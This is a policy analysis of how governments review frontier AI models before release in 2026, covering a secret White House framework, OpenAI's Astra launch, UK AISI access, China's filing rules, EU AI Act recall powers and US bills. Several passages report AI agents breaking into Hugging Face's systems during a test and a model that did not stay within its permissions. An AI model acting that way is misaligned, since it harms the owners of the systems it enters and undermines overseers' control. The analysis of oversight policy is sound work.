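The evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the export controls that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Anthropic negotiated those terms privately while its models were offline. The public evidence for OpenAI is CNBC's two sources and the company's account of the GPT-5.6 preview.

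### What the framework covers

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to finish a framework for the voluntary review of up to thirty days. A White House official says in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they met the deadline. On 4 August the White House presented the framework to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Almost everything known about its contents comes from people who attended that meeting or heard about it afterwards.

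Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, wrote on the day of the meeting that these three and Meta had yet to see details. Both could be right if the three companies saw an early draft but not the final text. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror existing evaluations. If so, it was mostly a written version of what officials had been doing since June.

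Under the framework, a developer can find out during a model's development whether the government considers the model covered. The framework was also supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These rules matter because the developer may be giving officials a version of the model with few safeguards, and a leak could help competitors and attackers.

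Several people told Axios that a model counts as a covered frontier model only if it is closed-source (the developer does not release its weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks.

The last condition may be broader than the order's threshold, which covers only cyber capabilities, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is also a national security risk. However, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says the review would reportedly apply only to models with the most advanced hacking capabilities.

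The second condition is also hard to apply because the framework, according to Axios' sources, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This matters for models like Luna. OpenAI limited access to it in the June preview even though it was weaker at hacking than the older GPT-5.5. A developer with a similar model would need to know whether officials compare it with the best model on the market, others of its size or some fixed level of skill. If they use the best model on the market, the threshold rises with every major launch, and a model that needed review in August might not need it the following spring.

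Even the length of the review is uncertain. SiliconANGLE says that companies would be expected to provide access at least 30 days before public release, which a developer planning a launch would treat as a minimum wait, but the order allows up to 30 days, which would be a maximum. SiliconANGLE may have misstated the order, but outsiders cannot check its account against the framework.

The order had assigned the framework's design to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Some officials thought this duplicated work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally.

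### The exclusion of open-weight models

Two reports, both based on unnamed sources, indicate that the review excludes open-weight models. Axios' sources had been briefed on the White House meetings. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a separate account from four people familiar with the 4 August discussions, three of whom said officials planned to review only closed models. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

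Excluding open-weight models is odd from a security point of view, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Officials would review only the launches that they could reverse later.

The administration's choice makes more sense if the open-weight models of most concern are Chinese. A voluntary American review depends on developers handing over their models early, and Chinese companies have little reason to do that. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to two leading Chinese families of open models. CAISI can still assess such models after publication, as it did with GLM-5.2.

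That defence does not apply to American open-weight models, whose developers could take part as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI. Leaving them out does little harm while the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. The risk grows if an American company decides to publish the weights of a model with abilities like Mythos's. Officials would then have to rely on some other power or persuasion.

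### The decision not to publish

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. More than a month later, CBS News found that nothing had changed. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place.

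Officials have offered little public explanation. The White House declined to tell Semafor whether it planned to release the framework's text, and did not answer repeated requests from CBS News. Classification explains only part of the secrecy. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

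Officials could reasonably keep some of the framework private. If they published a list of dangerous capabilities, foreign intelligence services could learn what they fear most, and developers could game tests they knew about. Detailed rules on how the government stores unreleased models might help someone steal them. Officials may also want to change the process quickly as models improve, which is easier with an unpublished document. None of these reasons requires them to conceal how long the review takes, who makes the decision or whether a company can contest it.

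More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made roughly this distinction in a letter to President Trump on 9 September. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argues that confidential priority access to such powerful technology raises serious questions of accountability. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) quotes the signatories as saying that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of its review.

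Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that led the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The interpretation also matters to developers, because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June on a disputed reading of the regulations. Developers cannot tell from the order whether officials might use them again if a company declines a review.

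The signatories also argued, according to The Next Web, that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies, because the White House briefed them and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that was not invited might have to decide whether to join a process without having seen its terms. The briefed companies can plan their launches around those terms and have less reason than outsiders to press for them to be published. Before the meeting, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called for a framework with "defined criteria, timelines", but officials could give those to OpenAI without sharing them with anyone else.

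According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the coalition argued that Congress needs the full framework as it considers AI legislation. Without it, lawmakers could pass a law that duplicates the existing review or leaves the same gaps. Several senators had already written to the administration for information by the time the Center for American Progress published its August article.

In that article, Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. Conner presents both examples as hypothetical and offers no evidence that either has happened.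 But someone who suspected favouritism could not check the decision against the criteria, because the criteria, and usually the decision itself, are secret.

In the October Lawfare article, Conner lists questions that were still open more than two months after officials finished the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, the last of these had become a practical problem for Britain.

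In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that government review before release is reasonable and proposes a way to make more of the process public. For decades, American export rules have published the criteria for which products need a licence, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish simple criteria for when a model needs review and keep the tests classified.

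The comparison fits some screens better than others. A company can look up the length of an encryption key in its own design, but it has to test a model to learn how well it hacks, and the result depends on the test. A limit based on the computing power used in training would be easy to check, though it would miss a small model with unusual skill. A published capability screen would be closer to what officials care about but would reveal more about their tests. Developers would still learn more from either than from the reported phrase "state-of-the-art."

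### How OpenAI launched Astra

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first flagship model to reach customers after officials finished the August framework. On 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below that level. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls.

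OpenAI had another reason for caution because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

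The first customers, a limited set of organisations, got access on 3 September. OpenAI said it would extend access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, which OpenAI planned to make more widely available through Daybreak.

In June, every customer had to wait about two weeks for the general release of GPT-5.6, even for the cheapest version. Most paying customers had to wait only days for Astra, and OpenAI put the lasting restriction on one kind of use. A bank could therefore use Astra to summarise contracts without waiting for a decision on who could use it to write exploits.

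### OpenAI's own rules and the government's requests

OpenAI's safety policy explains much of this caution. The 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the Critical level, so a finding about cyberattacks affected OpenAI's own researchers weeks before the launch. The policy does not require OpenAI to submit a model to the government, and it would have applied to Astra even if Trump had never signed the order.

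The government's part is harder to establish. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News. He added that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grow more capable. Altman had little reason to invent a review, so his account is good evidence that one happened. His praise is weak evidence of the review's quality, because OpenAI benefits from good relations with the officials who carried it out.

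Neither side has published the dates of the review, its findings or any resulting changes. Thirty days passed between the White House meeting on 4 August and the first customer access on 3 September, which would fit a full-length review that began on the day of the meeting. But OpenAI may have given officials the model earlier, and its own pauses may have determined the launch date.

OpenAI said publicly that it held the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request, but officials are not known to have asked for the August pauses or the limited first access. They may have had more influence over who gets the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had its own reason to keep that group small. If CNBC's sources are right about Daybreak, OpenAI decided to restrict access, but the government also approves the organisations in the programme.

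On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. OpenAI did not need a government objection to make this decision, because its internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its permissions. A benchmark of cyber capability, such as the one in the executive order, measures how well a model can attack a system when told to. A model could score the same as its predecessor and still be more likely to attack a system nobody had asked it to touch, so OpenAI's own tests remained necessary.

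### Other launches since August

The table compares Astra with other prominent models from the autumn. It includes only reviews disclosed by developers, officials or news reports, so a blank entry does not mean that no review took place.

| Model | First access in 2026 | General release | Known review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Apparently the same day | None disclosed |
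| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved American organisations | Not at launch | American testers reportedly had access before release; UK AISI did not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | Over the following days, without advanced cyber help | US government, according to Altman; UK AISI before public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Apparently the same day | The White House reportedly wanted American tests before UK AISI's |
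| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Apparently the same day | The White House reportedly wanted American tests before UK AISI's |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, restricted | Not at launch | UK AISI was testing it by 12 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Planned for October, then shelved | OpenAI's internal tests |

Developers first offered Mythos 5.1, Astra and Argon to only a few partners, but seem to have offered Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 models widely from the first day. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but this time no recall followed.

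Government review before launch now seems more common than a partner stage. The best evidence is a September remark by an unnamed senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Speaking about testing models at home before sharing them abroad, the official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, the government expects to review every frontier model from an American company, even though the order lets each company decline. But the official may have been exaggerating, and the table shows that few of the reviews have been confirmed.

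### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Until September, UK AISI usually tested the leading American models before their release. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its tests also produced most of the public information about weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards.

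Anthropic then left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, although similar American bodies had access. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Lutnick's letter had placed a similar restriction on Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not publicly said whether the government required this one. The Financial Times, citing British officials, suggested a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

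On 24 September Politico reported a more general restriction, in which ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official described this as existing policy and told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems first. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so it is better supported than most accounts of the administration's private requests.

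The American reason is understandable if a new model can find flaws in government systems. Each additional organisation with access increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak, and officials would want to repair their own systems before that happens. But UK AISI had been testing American models for years under confidentiality terms, often with CAISI. It also has a larger budget and staff than CAISI, so delaying its work may leave dangerous flaws undiscovered for longer in both countries.

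The request could still have left UK AISI time to test models before release if American agencies finished early enough. That would be consistent with De Zoete's statement that UK AISI had tested Astra before its public release. If the American agencies finished just before launch, UK AISI would have little or no time. OpenAI and Anthropic released their new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. If UK AISI had not received them by then, it could test the public versions like any other customer, but it could no longer report a jailbreak to the developer before attackers had the chance to find it. It would also need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

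On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, treats this as a reversal of the American policy and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan credited recent talks, including King Charles III's gathering of AI developers in Scotland.

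Narayan was more cautious than the headline. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he spoke of working with the American government and the companies to "retain" access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House may have dropped its policy, or American agencies may have finished testing. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

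### The White House Accord and its deadlines

During this dispute, the administration added the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which depends on the companies' own controls. Six companies signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign, although the company had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

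The accord sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. This should include covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the safeguards, and both should report to an independent committee of the board.

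These controls could catch problems that a short government review would miss, because they continue after a model's launch and cover its behaviour as well as its skill. But they leave more judgement to the developer, which hires the auditor and appoints the internal team. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and the document leaves open the possibility of its measures later becoming law.

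The administration set dates for some of this work after meeting the signatories on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agree to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also commit to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

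The technical controls have a looser schedule. According to the longer quotation from the statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, by 31 December the companies have to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls that would stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. A company could therefore meet the deadline and release its next model before those controls are working.

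## Binding rules: approval in China, withdrawal in the European Union, bills in Congress

Nobody can take a company to court for breaking the White House Accord, but China and the European Union have laws that can keep a model from the public, and members of Congress have proposed several more. China does its main check before a service opens to the public. The EU lets a developer launch first but can order the model off the market later. The American bills include versions of both approaches.

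### China: a filing before the public gets access

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to assess the chatbot's security and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require this for services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Most general chatbots qualify because people can use them to discuss or spread opinions.

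China used this method before ChatGPT was released. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes rules from March 2022 that required a filing and a security assessment for recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion, such as those that choose which videos a user sees.

The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires a specialist. The provider then submits the results to its local cyberspace office, which checks the documents and usually tests the model with its own questions before the national regulator completes the filing. Although the filing is not legally a licence, it works as a required approval in practice because a service that needs it cannot lawfully open to the public without it.

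The February 2024 version of China's technical standard for these assessments required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which ranged from calls to overthrow the government to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. Testers asked the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The second limit prevented a company from passing with a model that refused to discuss politics at all. A national standard replaced this version in November 2025 and kept the same general approach.

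The 31 risks do not include skill at cyberattacks, the only thing the American benchmark measures. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could pass if its answers were otherwise acceptable. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the measures also require providers to respect "core socialist values", and describes them as part of Beijing's wider control of online information. China's system is therefore good evidence that a government can review many AI services before launch, but not that it can review them for the dangers that worry American officials.

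By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is about two thirds more than the 748 at the end of 2025 reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration, which is open to products that call a model already on the national list. These products must show users the model's name and filing number. ABC Color points out that neither figure equals the number of Chinese models or AI companies. The regulator's totals also leave out failed and pending applications, so outsiders cannot calculate its rejection rate.

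The regulator continues to oversee products after filing. By July 2026, a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The same issue lists the state planning agency's announcement that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could eventually replace the interim measures.

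### Ernie Bot and the length of the wait

Baidu, the search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Users needed an invitation, while businesses could apply to use the model through Baidu's cloud service. The regulator published draft rules in April and final measures in July, which took effect on 15 August. On 31 August, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone, and several competitors did the same with their chatbots at about the same time. Baidu counted more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours.

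Ernie Bot therefore spent five and a half months in a restricted launch. That is a poor measure of how long a review takes, because the rules were not final for most of that time. They took effect only 16 days before the public launch, though officials had probably begun examining the model earlier. Baidu also used the months to improve the model. The case does show that a company can collect questions from invited users and sell access to businesses while it waits.

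The measures set no overall deadline for completing the assessment and filing. Apple's experience suggests that a foreign company can wait much longer than Baidu did. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, completed its Chinese filing on 8 July 2026, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the date the application entered the system, which is a guess from their format, the process took almost 13 months. Apple had begun offering the features in the United States in October 2024. Apple is also adding Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen has its own filing.

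### Open weights and business-only services in China

The interim measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank can run a model for its own analysts without a filing, and a developer can sell a model to factories for internal use. If one of those customers puts the model into a public chatbot, the exemption does not cover the chatbot.

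The measures regulate services and have no separate rule for open-weight models. A company that downloads a model's files and runs a public chatbot falls under them, but a developer that only publishes the files may not. The 2024 standard added that a provider building on someone else's model should choose one that has completed the filing. Filing therefore makes a model easier for other companies to use, which gives a Chinese developer a reason to file even if it plans to give the model away.

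As a result, foreign users can download a Chinese model that never passed China's strictest check, even though a release for download is the only kind that nobody can reverse. This gap makes sense if the aim is to control what people in China read, but the check does little to stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model.

### The European Union: no approval, but a duty to notify

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model in all 27 member countries on the day it chooses, without prior approval. Such a model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products.

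The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a threshold that the leading models passed years ago. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model on its own initiative. The launch doesn't have to wait for a decision in either case.

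All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. This list is much broader than the American benchmark. Most of the large American developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which moves part of this work earlier because signatories promise to report their risk assessment to the Commission's AI Office around the time of launch.

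### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Office can investigate a developer in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If that information is insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

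Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall covers systems that customers already have. Before using these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can accept binding promises from the developer instead.

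The European Union's power to withdraw a model differs from the American recall of June 2026 mainly in its legal basis. The Commerce Department had to adapt export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered a hosted model. The AI Act explicitly gives the Commission the power to recall a model, but it leaves the Commission much discretion. The Commission must base a demand to reduce a risk on the result of an evaluation, but the Act sets no such condition for a withdrawal.

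Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks the bigger danger is an order to stop using a system until the company can prove it complies. He expects these orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier European rules on privacy and network security.

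Other companies can also prompt an investigation. A business that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's developer has broken the rules, and employees can report anonymously. Companies in the European Union at least have a set place to send such reports, whereas officials in the United States heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak in phone calls from Amazon and other companies.

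### What the Commission has enforced since August

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

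According to Mondaq, the AI Office asked one group of developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The office also told more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data to provide one and to describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. The requests are titled "Simple request for information", but a company can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

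The Commission took a harder tone after reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." The Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

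The known enforcement up to early December consists of these requests and warnings. No fine, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model has become public. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office may be evaluating models in private. But a developer setting a launch date cannot yet tell how serious a problem must be before the Commission acts, or how quickly it would act.

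### Delayed launches in Europe

Developers have held products back from Europe, mostly for reasons other than the AI Act. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised privacy questions. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images. It complained that regulation was unpredictable, and its dispute with regulators was about using Europeans' personal data for training. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused Google's delay or Meta's decision.

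On the public evidence, European customers have so far waited longer for models because of American security policy than because of the EU's AI Act. In 2026, the Fable 5 recall cut off European customers along with everyone else, the GPT-5.6 preview began with companies based in the United States, and Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations. A developer might also have postponed a European launch because of the AI Act without announcing it. The Commission would probably know, but etailment reports that it declined to discuss which model versions are available in the EU.

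### The bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law requires developers to have a model evaluated before release. The table shows the main proposals that would require evaluation or let officials shut a model down.

| Bill and main sponsors | Before release | Government's power afterwards | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | The Energy Department tests models above a computing threshold | Fines of at least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
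| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | The NSA receives the model's weights at least 21 days ahead | Fines of at least $100,000 a day | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety assessments and independent audits | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model by emergency order | In the House, with 11 co-sponsors |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The developer builds a way to shut the system down | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a shutdown | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
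| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | No release of superintelligence | Advanced development stops until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |

The bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to required approval. It would allow developers to deploy a model only if they comply with a testing programme at the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer might comply with the programme without passing its tests, so the bill's effect would depend on whether the department could keep a model off the market because of a bad result. The department would have only 90 days to set up the programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that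 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

The Secure A.I. Development Act would instead mainly require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least three weeks before sale, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. That is shorter than the executive order's thirty days, but compulsory, and the summary mentions no power to reject the model. With the weights, the agency could test the model without the developer watching, but there would be another copy for a spy to steal. The fine is small for a large developer. A month of violations would cost about $3 million at the minimum rate.

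Two of the bills focus on emergencies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if only the developer's own staff were using it. Internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had the model. The FRONTIER Act would also create a senior Commerce official to license the independent organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow shutdown orders only in certain catastrophic incidents, and would require developers to maintain the technical means to carry them out.

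The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest, with a ban on superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to stop it. If a model had to meet only one of them, the ban could cover models that already exist.

### Why none of them has become law

Senate leaders tried to write a compromise in September. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed aide and an unnamed lobbyist who described a "duty of care". The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed letting a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, which Anthropic had no quick way to do in June.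 The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The November elections then gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

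President Trump is another obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, they would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Ending a filibuster looks achievable because several of the bills have Republican sponsors, but overriding a veto would require many Republicans to vote against their own president.

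States have moved faster than Congress. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reports. California already has a similar law, and Illinois will add independent audits. These laws make developers disclose how they handle risks but do not require state approval before a launch.

### The companies' own proposals

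On the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI asked for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. On 30 November, according to Grande (2026), the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases.

Anthropic has drafted a bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* relays an October Politico story based on three people familiar with the effort. The company confirmed to Reuters that the bill reflects its published proposals. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators examine the models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

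The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

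Such a law would have made the June recall much harder. Commerce would have needed evidence of a billion-dollar danger, while Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that weaker models could also find. A judge might have sided with the government after hearing about Mythos's other abilities, but Anthropic would have had a chance to answer first. The draft would make testing compulsory but also protect developers from the kind of order Anthropic received.

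Critics of such proposals suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025, before the government had restricted any of its models. The economic part of the argument is sound. Much of the cost of compliance, such as lawyers and a testing team, is about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so it takes a larger share of the small company's income.

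Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework would exempt small companies. Its rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The exemption considerably weakens the charge that regulation favors the leading companies, although a fast-growing challenger would still face the costs just as it began to threaten them. The bill would also override some state laws, which would save money mainly for companies large enough to be subject to those laws.

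Trump drew a different conclusion from the companies' calls for regulation, asking in a post quoted by WLRN when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the leading companies, then protecting their position can't be why they ask for such rules. But companies can support regulation in general and still lobby for a mild version, and the high threshold in Anthropic's draft fits that pattern.

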